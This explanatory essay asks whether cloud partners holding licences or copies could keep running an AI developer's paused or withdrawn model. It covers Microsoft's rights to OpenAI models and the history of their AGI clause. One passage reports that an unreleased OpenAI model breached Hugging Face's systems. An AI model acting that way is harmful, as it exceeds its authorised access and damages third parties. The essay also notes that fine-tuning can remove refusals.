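# Whether a Partner's Licence Could Get Around an AI Developer's Pause

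## What a pause is and what a partner can hold

Companies that build large AI models rarely bring them to market alone. Training and running a model takes more computers than most developers own, so developers rent from the big cloud companies. The cloud companies in turn invest in the developers, sell access to their models and build them into their own products. This arrangement works well enough while everyone wants the model in use. It is much less clear what happens if the developer decides a model is too dangerous to run and another company already has a copy or a contractual right to one.

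A pause here is a developer's decision, for safety reasons, to withhold a finished model, withdraw a deployed one or stop training a new one. A partner is a company with a licence to the developer's technology, a copy of its models or the right to sell access to them.

The main cases involve five companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Microsoft, which runs the Azure cloud, has backed OpenAI since 2019. Under their agreement, as amended in April, it has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft still held about 27% of OpenAI, according to the filing covered in om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Amazon sells access to Claude through Bedrock, and Google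 does so through Vertex AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, put their combined holding at about 28% and noted that both also rent chips to Anthropic and sell AI that competes with Claude. Owning part of a developer does not necessarily give a partner a say in whether it pauses. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares with almost no voting rights, held mainly by business partners.

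Most of the contracts between these companies are confidential, or public only with passages blacked out. Outsiders rely on announcements, securities filings and press reports. An announcement is a summary by one or both of the parties. It can show that a licence exists and when it ends, but rarely when the developer has to hand over a model or what either side may do if they disagree about safety.

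### Three forms of pause

Stopping training leaves a partner with the least to work with, because the partner can't run a model that hasn't been trained, whatever rights its contract includes. But training happens in stages, and developers save copies along the way. The first stage teaches the model to predict text. Later stages, often reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for answers and actions that score well), make it useful as an assistant or agent. If the developer halts a later stage, the model from the earlier stages still exists as a file, quite possibly in a partner's data centre.

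OpenAI did something like this in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold at that date. OpenAI's stated reasons were that one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that there were early signs that a different model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks unaided. The pause delayed further training, but the partly trained models still existed.

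A withheld model exists, but its developer has chosen not to release it, so the question is whether anyone else has a copy. Astra fell somewhere between this form of pause and the previous one. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet tighter security rules. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that the model reached OpenAI's highest danger level for cybersecurity, and it was preparing a release with stronger safeguards.

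A developer can also keep a model from the public while partners are already offering it. In April 2026 Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, to participants in Project Glasswing rather than putting it on general sale. Glasswing is a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic listed four routes to the model: its own service, Bedrock, Vertex AI and Microsoft's equivalent, Microsoft Foundry. Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), announced its version on 7 April in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), and Gerstenhaber (2026) announced Google's the same day. Most people would have called the model unreleased even though three cloud companies were helping to distribute it, so an outsider can learn little about who has a model from hearing that it is "withheld".

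Withdrawal means ending access to a model that customers already use. A partner matters most here because the model may already be running on the partner's computers, with the partner's customers depending on it. The best-known recent case, though not strictly a pause, came in June 2026, when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed Anthropic to limit foreigners' access to its newest models. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch them off for everyone, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026) reported the next day. So a developer can withdraw a widely sold model within about a day. The episode is weaker evidence about a developer acting alone, because a partner that wanted to keep serving those models would probably have had to answer to the government as well as Anthropic.

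Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic now makes an unconditional promise to pause. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It replaced that commitment with a narrower one in February 2026. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic will delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe and it cannot yet match them. It may also pause in other circumstances. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI commits to halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI is rewriting that document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

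Anthropic's stated reason for the change was that a developer pausing alone could leave AI development to others with weaker protections. A partner that carried on with the paused developer's own model would raise the same worry more directly. These policies are promises about the developer's own conduct, so they bind a partner only if a contract extends them to that partner.

### Weights, code and the rights to use them

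A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model's output is good. To answer a question, software breaks the text into small pieces called tokens, converts them into numbers and puts those through a long series of calculations with the weights. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Anyone who has the weights, the code to run them and enough computers can therefore run the model without the developer.

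The inference code carries out the loop. For the largest models, writing it takes serious engineering, because the weights do not fit on one chip and the code has to spread the work over many. The architecture is the plan of how the calculations fit together, and the weights cannot be used without it. A partner with the weights and the architecture could write its own inference code, given good engineers and some time, but inference code is no use without weights to run. OpenAI (2025) named architecture, weights, inference code and fine-tuning code as separate items when it summarised the terms it agreed with Microsoft that October, and a contract can grant one of them while withholding another.

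Many of a model's safeguards are also outside the weights. Developers commonly run classifiers, smaller programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. AWS (2026) described two Anthropic models from June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as the same model with and without such classifiers. Fable 5 went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of customers. A partner that could run a model may therefore not be able to run it as safely as the developer did.

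Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change what it does. An engineer trains the model on new examples, which adjusts its weights slightly, usually at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. A bank might fine-tune a model to read loan documents better. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to stop refusing certain requests, so the right to fine-tune matters in a safety dispute. It requires either access to the weights or a service in which whoever holds the weights does the training for the customer.

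Distillation can give a company some of a strong model's abilities without access to its weights. The company asks the model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model to imitate them. The second model has its own weights and belongs to whoever trained it. If the developer later withdraws the original model, that stops further collection but does not remove the answers already collected or any model trained on them.

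A licence is permission to use another company's intellectual property within a stated scope and for a stated time. The scope matters most, because running a model inside one's own products, altering it, and using it to build a competitor are different permissions. An exclusive licence shuts out other licensees, but whether a licence is exclusive doesn't settle what the licensee may do with the model.

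A distribution right is narrower. It lets a partner sell access to a model, but not necessarily change the model or build on it. For example, customers can buy Mythos 5's answers from Amazon through Bedrock. According to the product listing, AWS's *Claude Mythos 5*, Amazon offers the model under the customer's agreement with AWS, the AWS service terms and a separate end-user licence for the model. The listing doesn't show what Amazon itself may do with the model, which depends on its contract with Anthropic.

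### Custody and permission

Custody is physical control of a copy of the weights and of the computers that run it. Permission is what the contract allows, whether or not the partner has custody. People confuse the two because they come together in ordinary business. In a joint statement with OpenAI before the April 2026 amendment, for example, Microsoft described itself as having an "exclusive license and access" to OpenAI's intellectual property, though a license and access are separate things. A partner can have one without the other, as two invented cases show.

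Suppose a developer, Alder, has a medical model that runs in the data centres of a hosting company, Brook. The weights are on Brook's machines and Brook's staff know how to run them, but the contract lets Brook do so only as long as Alder agrees. Alder discovers that the model gives dangerous advice about drug doses and withdraws its agreement. Brook can still run the model but no longer has the right to, so it has custody without permission. If Brook carries on, Alder has to go to court, and the model keeps answering questions until a judge orders Brook to stop or Brook gives in.

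Now suppose that a carmaker, Corrie, has paid for the right to use every model that Alder finishes before 2030. Alder finishes one in 2028, decides that it is too dangerous to release and never sends Corrie the file. Corrie has permission to use the model but can't run it until a court orders Alder to deliver a copy. Corrie can sue, but whether it would win depends on whether Alder promised to deliver each new model or only agreed that Corrie could use whatever it received.

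Delay helps a partner that has the file, so Brook's model keeps running while the lawyers argue, whereas Corrie's does not. If a developer wants to pause because of an immediate danger, the weeks before a ruling may matter most, which makes custody more important than it would be in a dispute over money. But a clear "no" in the agreement would probably be enough to stop most large listed companies, because they do not lightly breach contracts with their suppliers in public. Custody matters most where the contract is vague and each side can honestly believe it is right.

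A partner may also have only partial custody of a model's weights. It may own the building while the developer's employees operate the machines inside, or it may store the weights in encrypted form while the developer keeps the key. In either case the weights are on the partner's premises, but the partner could not simply start the model.

### Four questions to ask of any partner

Whether a partner could get around a pause depends on four questions, which are best taken in this order:

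1. **Does the partner have the model?** This is the question of custody. It includes whether the developer has to hand over new models as it finishes them, and whether a copy that the partner received earlier is still in its possession after a withdrawal.
2. **May it use the model?** This depends on the licence or distribution right: its scope, its end date, and whether the developer can suspend it for safety reasons.
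3. **Could it run or improve the model without the developer's help?** A partner may have both the file and the right to use it and still lack the inference code, the staff or the computers. Running a model as it stands is also a good deal easier than training a better one from it.
4. **Would anything else stop it?** The law might, or the partner's own safety policy, or its commercial interests. A partner that kept a paused model in service could find that the developer never sent it another.

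If the answer to the first question is no, most of the danger from a withheld or withdrawn model is gone, though the partner might still have distilled outputs or knowledge of the developer's methods. For a halted training run, the third question matters more, because the partner would have to finish the work itself.

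## Which OpenAI models Microsoft may use

The public knows much more about Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology than about which of OpenAI's files Microsoft has. The main evidence on the licence is two announcements, dated 28 October 2025 and 27 April 2026, and some remarks by Microsoft's executives to investors. When Microsoft (2025) reported the October deal to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it attached the blog post announcing it as an exhibit, so investors read the same short summary as everyone else.

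A fuller text of the Microsoft agreement may become public if OpenAI lists its shares. US rules generally require a company that goes public to file its most important contracts, which would probably include this one, though the company can black out some passages. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had submitted a confidential draft of a stock-market prospectus in June 2026 but had not settled on timing.

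### The October 2025 terms

Under the October terms, as OpenAI summarised them, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. The summary defines neither word and does not limit "models" to those OpenAI has released. OpenAI listed only its consumer hardware as wholly outside Microsoft's rights.

In 2019 OpenAI said it planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. By October 2025 Microsoft's rights had expanded to include models made after AGI is reached, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

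Those four words are the only safety condition on Microsoft's licence in either announcement. Their effect depends on who decides what is appropriate, which is unclear from OpenAI's summary. OpenAI has something close to a veto over Microsoft's use of post-AGI models if it makes that decision, but no veto if Microsoft only has to be satisfied with its own safeguards. The companies may also have agreed on a standard that neither controls.

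OpenAI also limited the condition to models made after AGI, but a developer can have good reason to pause well before then. In August 2026, OpenAI worried that Astra might carry out serious cyberattacks, which a model could do without outperforming people at most jobs. On a plain reading, the guardrails would not have applied to Astra.

Microsoft's rights to research IP had a shorter term. OpenAI defined research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, and gave "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example. These rights were to last through 2030 or until an expert panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI said research IP does not include model architecture, weights, inference code, fine-tuning code or anything to do with data-centre hardware and software. Microsoft keeps its rights to all of those.

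Microsoft had rights to research IP, but for a shorter time than it had rights to models and products.

### What changed in April 2026, and what may not have

In April, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would keep its licence for models and products through 2032, but that the licence would no longer be exclusive. That lets OpenAI license other companies, but it doesn't make a pause any easier to enforce against Microsoft.

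The amended agreement could make a pause harder to enforce outside Microsoft. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud, and it already had deals with Google and Amazon, as Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Each additional company that runs OpenAI's models would also have to cooperate in a withdrawal.

The April announcement does not mention research IP or safety guardrails, but this is poor evidence that the companies dropped those terms. OpenAI may have left them out because they had not changed. The April deal was an amendment, and an amendment normally keeps in force any terms it does not change. The announcement also left out OpenAI's October commitment to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and that business clearly continued. In its results that July, Microsoft (2026) reported that its backlog of commercial orders had grown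 84% in a year with OpenAI included and 25% without it.

But the research terms could hardly have survived unchanged, because they were due to end early if a panel verified AGI, and both Willison and Foley concluded from the April announcement that the AGI clause was gone. The companies may have made 2030 a fixed end date, dropped Microsoft's research rights, or folded them into the licence that runs through 2032, but there isn't enough public information to tell which. The guardrails applied to models made after AGI, so if the contract no longer has a test for AGI, it is also unclear when they would start to apply.

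Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave the broadest account of the new deal two days later, on the company's April earnings call. Kirk Materne, an analyst at Evercore, asked what investors should take from the deal. According to Microsoft's transcript, Nadella began by saying that the company had a royalty-free frontier model, "with all the IP rights", until 2032, "and we fully plan to exploit it."

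Nadella probably meant that Microsoft would make money from the intellectual property, which is what executives and lawyers routinely mean by exploiting it. He was speaking to investors about products that Microsoft already sells. Earlier on the same call, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, made a similar point about profit margins, saying that the IP Microsoft gets from its partnerships is "free to us for a long time". Materne's was the only analyst question about the new terms, according to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft’s Q3 FY26 Take-Aways*, and nobody asked about safety. Nadella's remark is good evidence that Microsoft means to keep selling products built on OpenAI's models until 2032, but weak evidence that "all the IP rights" includes research IP. It doesn't show what Microsoft would do if OpenAI asked it to stop using a model.

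All of this language is looser than a contract's. OpenAI says its products will ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support them, which, read literally, allows an exception only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling. Foley paraphrased this as "unable or unwilling", which is probably what the companies meant. The companies also described the October deal slightly differently. On Microsoft's (2025) earnings call the day after the announcement, Nadella said that Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI or through 2030, whereas OpenAI had mentioned only AGI.

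### Whether a withheld model is a licensed model or research IP

OpenAI's October summary is ambiguous about whether Microsoft may use a model that OpenAI finishes but decides not to release. OpenAI counted models meant only for internal use as research IP, which could include a withheld model, since OpenAI would use it internally or not at all. But in the next sentence OpenAI excluded weights from research IP and confirmed that Microsoft keeps its rights to them. It is hard to see how a model can be research IP when its weights are not.

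OpenAI would have a decent argument that the model is research IP. Courts often let a specific term prevail over a general one, and the line about internal models is more specific than the line about weights. OpenAI also began the line about weights with "Beyond that", which could mean "apart from those internal models". In that case, Microsoft keeps its rights to the weights of every model except the internal ones. If Microsoft kept the internal models' weights too, the line about internal models would have almost no effect, and courts try not to read a term as pointless. OpenAI also has a commercial argument, because Microsoft wants its models mainly to sell products built on them and has less obvious need of a model that OpenAI doesn't sell itself.

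Microsoft would first point to the word "intended". If OpenAI trained a model for ChatGPT and held it back after a bad safety test, it had originally intended to release the model, not to keep it for internal use only. OpenAI described the models affected by its August 2026 training pause as intended for deployment, so it would struggle to call them internal models afterwards.

Microsoft could also argue that if OpenAI could move a model out of the main licence just by deciding not to release it, it could do the same in a dispute over money, and Microsoft's rights through 2032 would be worth much less than Nadella told investors. US contract law generally implies a duty of good faith, which might stop OpenAI from using the label as a pretext, but a real safety decision would be much harder to attack on that ground. Finally, the companies had clearly considered models far more capable than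 today's, and they chose to license those to Microsoft with guardrails rather than exclude them.

One possible compromise is that Microsoft keeps its rights to the weights of every model, while the research category covers information about how OpenAI made the internal ones, such as training methods and experimental results. This reading fits OpenAI's definition of research IP as "confidential methods" and gives the line about weights its ordinary meaning. It fits poorly with OpenAI's example, which refers to "models" rather than "methods".

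Microsoft seems to have the better argument if OpenAI trained a model to sell and decided late to withhold it, but OpenAI seems to have the better argument if it built the model to help its own researchers and never planned to offer it to customers. The difficult case is a general-purpose model that OpenAI's staff use for months while the company decides whether to release it. A court would probably look at what OpenAI wrote at the time, including launch plans, product tests and what it told Microsoft to expect.

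### The same model in 2027, 2031 and 2033

To see the effect of the dates, suppose OpenAI trains a model called Dunnock for release. In final testing, OpenAI finds that Dunnock could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, so it withholds the model. Suppose also that no panel has verified AGI and that Microsoft already has a copy of Dunnock, so the only question is whether Microsoft is allowed to use it.

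| Year in which OpenAI withholds Dunnock | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Microsoft has rights whether Dunnock is a licensed model or research IP. | Microsoft has rights if Dunnock is a licensed model. If it is research IP, the answer depends on whether Microsoft's research rights survived the amendment. |
| 2031 | Microsoft has rights if Dunnock is a licensed model. If it is research IP, those rights ended with 2030. | Microsoft has rights if Dunnock is a licensed model. If it is research IP, Microsoft has none unless the companies extended its research rights past 2030. |
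| 2033 | Microsoft's rights have ended. | Microsoft's rights have ended, unless the companies have renewed the licence. |

The 2027 row is the most surprising. Under the October terms, OpenAI would gain little by showing that Dunnock is research IP, because Microsoft would have rights to it anyway. OpenAI might gain something if the two kinds of rights differ. The right to use research IP could let Microsoft study a model and learn from it, but not sell access to it. OpenAI's summary covers how long the rights last but includes little about what each allows Microsoft to do.

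Under the April terms, the same argument could matter a great deal in 2027. If the amendment ended Microsoft's research rights and internal models still count as research, Microsoft lost its claim to those models nearly five years early. The amendment, which the companies presented as a simplification, may therefore have made it easier for OpenAI to keep a dangerous model to itself, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the contract.

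By 2031, Dunnock's classification determines whether Microsoft may use it under the October terms too. For the last two years of the licence, Microsoft would have rights to Dunnock if it were a licensed model but not if it were research IP. If a panel had verified AGI in 2028, for example, that difference would have started then, and Microsoft would also have had to meet the guardrails condition to use any model made after that verification.

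In 2033 Microsoft still has its copy of Dunnock, but its permission to use it has run out. Like Brook, the hosting company, it could run the model but has no right to. The contract may require Microsoft to delete its copies, or give it some months to move customers to something else. It seems unlikely that "through 2032" limits only which new models Microsoft receives and lets it keep using the older ones. Nadella talked about having access "all the way to '32", which sounds like an end date for use.

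An unpublished clause could override what the table shows for any of the three dates. Many technology licences let the owner suspend use in an emergency, and Microsoft's licence might too, though neither announcement mentions such a right.

### Who runs OpenAI's models on Azure

OpenAI's weights can be on Microsoft's computers for two different reasons. One is that OpenAI rents computers from Azure. Nadella described OpenAI as a large customer for both AI chips and ordinary computing, according to Microsoft's transcript of the April call. When OpenAI trains or runs a model on rented machines, Microsoft owns the building and the hardware, but OpenAI controls the work. A cloud provider in that position is not normally allowed to open its customer's files.

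Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models to business customers through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and uses them in its Copilot assistants. Microsoft provides these services itself, and there is good evidence that its engineers work closely on how the models run. On the October 2025 call, according to Microsoft's transcript, Nadella said that the company had raised the number of tokens each chip could process by more than 30% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Engineers get gains like that by rewriting parts of the inference code, or by changing how they group customers' requests and spread the calculations over many chips.

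Nadella gave stronger evidence in July 2026 when he said, according to Microsoft's transcript, that the Microsoft-designed Maia 200 chip was now running both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own. A model built for one maker's chips won't run on another's without changes. Engineers have to rewrite the code for the main calculations, often convert the weights into a number format that suits the new chip, and check that the model's answers are still correct. Whoever does this needs working access to the weights, and Microsoft's engineers are the obvious people to do it for a Microsoft chip.

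So Microsoft very probably has custody of the OpenAI models it sells and the skill to run them, though the evidence falls a little short of proof. OpenAI's staff may have done some of the work, and the contract may restrict who can open or copy the files. Nadella also did not name the models that run on Maia 200, so the newest ones may not be among them.

This does not show that Microsoft gets models OpenAI has not released. A right to use a model is of little practical value without the weights, as with the carmaker Corrie, and neither announcement includes a duty to deliver them or a timetable for doing so. OpenAI might have to hand a model over when training ends, when its own staff start to use the model, when it launches, or when Microsoft asks. Microsoft would probably have Dunnock before OpenAI had finished the safety tests if the duty arose at the end of training, but would never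 receive it if the duty arose only at launch.

The promise in OpenAI's April announcement to ship products first on Azure suggests that Microsoft gets models before they launch. For a model to be ready on Azure on launch day, Microsoft's engineers need time to fit it to their chips and test it with real products, which probably takes weeks. If OpenAI withheld a model in the last weeks before launch, Microsoft might therefore already have a copy, though it would have less reason to have one earlier. The promise does not help Microsoft obtain a model that never launches, because it covers only the order in which OpenAI ships products and does not require OpenAI to ship any.

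OpenAI can also keep a new model off Microsoft's machines from the start. Under the October terms, as OpenAI summarised them, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI has since planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own AI chips, according to Foley. If OpenAI trained and tested a model outside Azure, Microsoft would get it only when OpenAI sent it, unless the contract let Microsoft demand it sooner.

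Microsoft would be in a much stronger position if OpenAI withdrew a model it had already released. OpenAI could not call a model internal after selling it to the public, so it would lose the argument about research IP. Microsoft would already be running the model for its own customers, under a licence that appears to last through 2032. To stop it, OpenAI would need Microsoft's agreement or a right of suspension in the unpublished contract.

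## How the AGI clause worked and what its removal changed

For nearly seven years, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI included an AGI clause, under which Microsoft would lose some of its rights if OpenAI reached AGI. The companies made the clause harder to trigger in 2023, removed most of its effect in 2025 and appear to have dropped it in April 2026, weakening what had looked like a ready-made limit on what a partner could do with very powerful AI.

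### The 2019 contract

Microsoft and OpenAI kept their original contract confidential until 2026, when it became public as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit over OpenAI's future between Elon Musk, one of its founders, and Sam Altman, its chief executive. The contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses almost the same definition.

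That definition works better in a statement of principles than in a contract. "Most economically valuable work" could mean more than half of all jobs, or the jobs that account for more than half of all pay. It is unclear whether physical work such as plumbing counts. The definition also refers to a single system, so lawyers could have argued about whether a team of AI agents with different skills qualified.

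OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare that AGI had arrived, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft had no vote, though it could presumably have sued if it thought the board was acting in bad faith. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about agreeing to this in 2019 because industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*.

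The Verge quoted the definition but not the words that would have ended Microsoft's rights, and other accounts disagree about what those words would have done. Willison wrote that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. The Information described a power to cut off Microsoft's access. Ars Technica reported in *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* that the clause would have scrapped the exclusivity deal, a much smaller loss.

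It is also unclear whether Microsoft would have lost the models it already had. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI referred to licensing "pre-AGI technologies", which suggests that Microsoft would have kept older models and had no right to the AGI. On that reading, if the board had declared a new model to be AGI in 2024, Microsoft could have kept selling GPT-4 but not the new model. If the clause also covered existing models, Microsoft would have had to remove GPT-4 from its products too.

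### The 2023 profit test

In 2023 the companies agreed on a second test, which became known as "sufficient AGI". Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion, according to a December 2024 report by The Information that Willison quoted. The report was based on documents OpenAI had given to investors.

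The test makes sense as a financial term because OpenAI limited how much its early investors could earn, and Microsoft would not want to lose the technology before it could earn its share. But profit is a poor measure of general intelligence, since a company can make a lot of money from a system that does one thing well. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit target as an addition to the older requirement that the AI outperform people at most valuable work, so the companies may have dealt with this problem by requiring both.

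The test required only the "ability" to generate the profits, so OpenAI might have been able to rely on a forecast instead of earning them first. But Microsoft could easily have disputed a forecast of $100 billion in profit, especially as OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, as The Decoder noted. The test would have given Microsoft something close to a veto if Microsoft had to agree to the forecast, but it would have constrained OpenAI's board very little if the board could approve its own forecast.

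Reports also conflict on how the new test affected the old one. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. But in 2025 The Information reported that Microsoft had access through 2030 unless OpenAI's board decided that its AI could outsmart humans. Perhaps the 2024 source meant that the profit target was too distant to matter before 2030. Or the profit test may have had separate consequences and left the 2019 definition and the board's original power in place.

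By 2025 the companies took that power seriously. OpenAI's executives, including Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's Nadella doubted that anyone could reach that benchmark, according to a press report summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*. Microsoft could veto OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company, and it withheld its approval to press for the clause's removal, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information.

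### The expert panel

Microsoft got most of what it needed in October 2025, although the clause remained. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration, so OpenAI could no longer end any of Microsoft's rights on its own. Nothing in the announcement let Microsoft or the panel start the process if OpenAI had a model that met the definition but did not declare it.

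The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies did not announce who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or even what AGI meant. The companies also didn't mention an appeal or a deadline for a decision. Those details would matter in a dispute, because Microsoft would presumably keep its rights while the panel decided.

More important, the October terms changed what would happen if the panel agreed with OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its research rights, and OpenAI would stop owing it a share of new revenue. Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products, though. AGI could once have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best technology, but from October the main risk was to Microsoft's income and its advantage over other cloud companies.

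The panel had been in place for four months when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. To reassure people that its older deal with Microsoft still held, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with the company on 27 February. The two companies confirmed that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed. They did not publish the definition, which could have been the 2019 wording, the profit test or something they wrote in October. They announced the amended agreement on 27 April.

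### Whether OpenAI could have used the clause to enforce a pause

Suppose OpenAI had trained a model called Siskin that was extremely good at shutting down power grids but mediocre at accounting, law and most other work. OpenAI decided that nobody should run it, but Microsoft wanted to.

No version of the AGI clause would have helped OpenAI, because the clause depended on how capable or profitable a model was, and Siskin is dangerous without being especially general or lucrative. Siskin doesn't outperform people at most valuable work, so it falls outside the 2019 definition. To meet the profit test, OpenAI would have had to argue that a model it refused to sell could earn about $100 billion. In 2025, a competent panel would have rejected a declaration that Siskin was AGI.

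Under the 2019 contract, only the board had a say in declaring AGI, so it might have been tempted to do so anyway. But the duty of good faith would have applied here too. If the board had called Siskin AGI when its own tests showed otherwise, it would have been in a weak position, and Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake, would have had a strong reason to sue.

The clause would have been more useful against a model that was both dangerous and broadly capable. The two could plausibly occur together, since many of the worst fears about AI, such as people losing control of it, are about systems that can do almost anything a person can. If OpenAI had built such a model under the 2019 contract, its board could have honestly declared it AGI, and Microsoft would probably have had no right to it, leaving OpenAI free to withhold it.

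Even so, the clause was a clumsy way to enforce a pause. A pause can be short, like OpenAI's two-week halt in August 2026, but declaring AGI would have permanently changed a contract worth billions. The clause also applied only to Microsoft. No published account describes a requirement that OpenAI stop using or selling an AGI once it had declared one, so the clause would have restrained commercial use only if OpenAI's board wanted it to.

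Withdrawing an existing model would have been harder still. If Microsoft kept its rights to pre-AGI models, declaring a new model to be AGI would not have stopped Microsoft from selling an old one that turned out to be dangerous. Microsoft would also have kept any weights it already had.

From October 2025, declaring AGI would have achieved much less, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models continued after AGI. The one narrow exception was an AGI that OpenAI built purely for its own research and that counted as research IP. Microsoft's rights to that model would have ended once the panel verified AGI.

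### What "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" covers

The main evidence that the clause has gone is OpenAI's April 2026 announcement that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Under the October terms, the revenue share was due to last until the panel verified AGI. The new wording clearly removes AGI as a reason to stop paying, but it refers only to the payments.

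Most commentators read the phrase about technology progress as the end of the whole clause. Willison qualified this reading with "as far as I can tell", and Ars Technica called the phrase "an apparent reference" to the clause. Foley was more confident. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, argued that technology progress must include AGI "under any reasonable logic", and said the expert panel was gone too. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that the clause had been dropped.

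That is weaker evidence than it seems, because at least four of the five relied on the same phrase. Field is surely right that technology progress includes AGI, but this shows only that AGI no longer affects the payments. Field gave no separate source for the claim that the panel had ended.

A better test is to take each consequence that AGI had under the October terms and see what the April announcement did to it.

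| What AGI would have changed under the October 2025 terms | Position after the April 2026 announcement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share with Microsoft would have ended. | Payments run through 2030 regardless of AGI, up to a total cap. |
| Microsoft's licence would have stopped being exclusive. | The licence is already non-exclusive. |
| Azure would have lost its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. | OpenAI can already sell all its products through any cloud. |
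| Microsoft's research rights would have ended, if they had not already expired. | The companies did not mention them. |
| New models would have come with a condition about safety guardrails. | The companies did not mention it. |
| A limit on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology might have lifted. | The companies did not mention it. |

AGI therefore no longer affects the payments or exclusivity. In principle, the companies could have kept a definition of AGI, and even the panel, to decide when Microsoft's research rights end or when the guardrails start.

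This seems unlikely. OpenAI presented the amendment as a way to simplify the partnership and make it more predictable, and an unresolved argument about AGI would do neither. In February the companies had confirmed the AGI definition and process under a separate heading, but two months later they mentioned neither. If the process had survived, they had an obvious reason to mention it again. The whole clause has very probably gone, but the announcement is clear only about its effect on revenue and exclusivity.

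In July, Malik (2026) reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that the companies had revised their deal "again". But they had already announced the main change in that report, Microsoft's loss of exclusive access, in April, so the report is probably not evidence of another amendment.

### Whether the clause was worth keeping

Removing the clause arguably took away a check on the commercial use of very powerful AI. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the 2019 contract gave its board a way to put that mission ahead of a partner's business. Willison quoted a 2023 joke by the finance writer Matt Levine, who imagined OpenAI's board handing investors their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to running the AI for everyone's benefit. The contract was meant to make something like this possible.

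Under the April terms, as far as the companies have described them, no level of capability ends Microsoft's licence before its expiry date. Field also noted that OpenAI may now never have to announce that it has reached AGI. A declaration followed by a panel's verdict would have been hard to keep secret because so much money depended on it, so governments and the public would have had a warning even if Microsoft's model rights had stayed the same.

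But the companies had already given up most of the check in October 2025, when they extended Microsoft's rights to models made after AGI. That change, six months before the clause was removed, ended the OpenAI board's ability to withhold an AGI from Microsoft. The process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached AGI remained, but a decision that it had would have had fairly modest consequences for safety.

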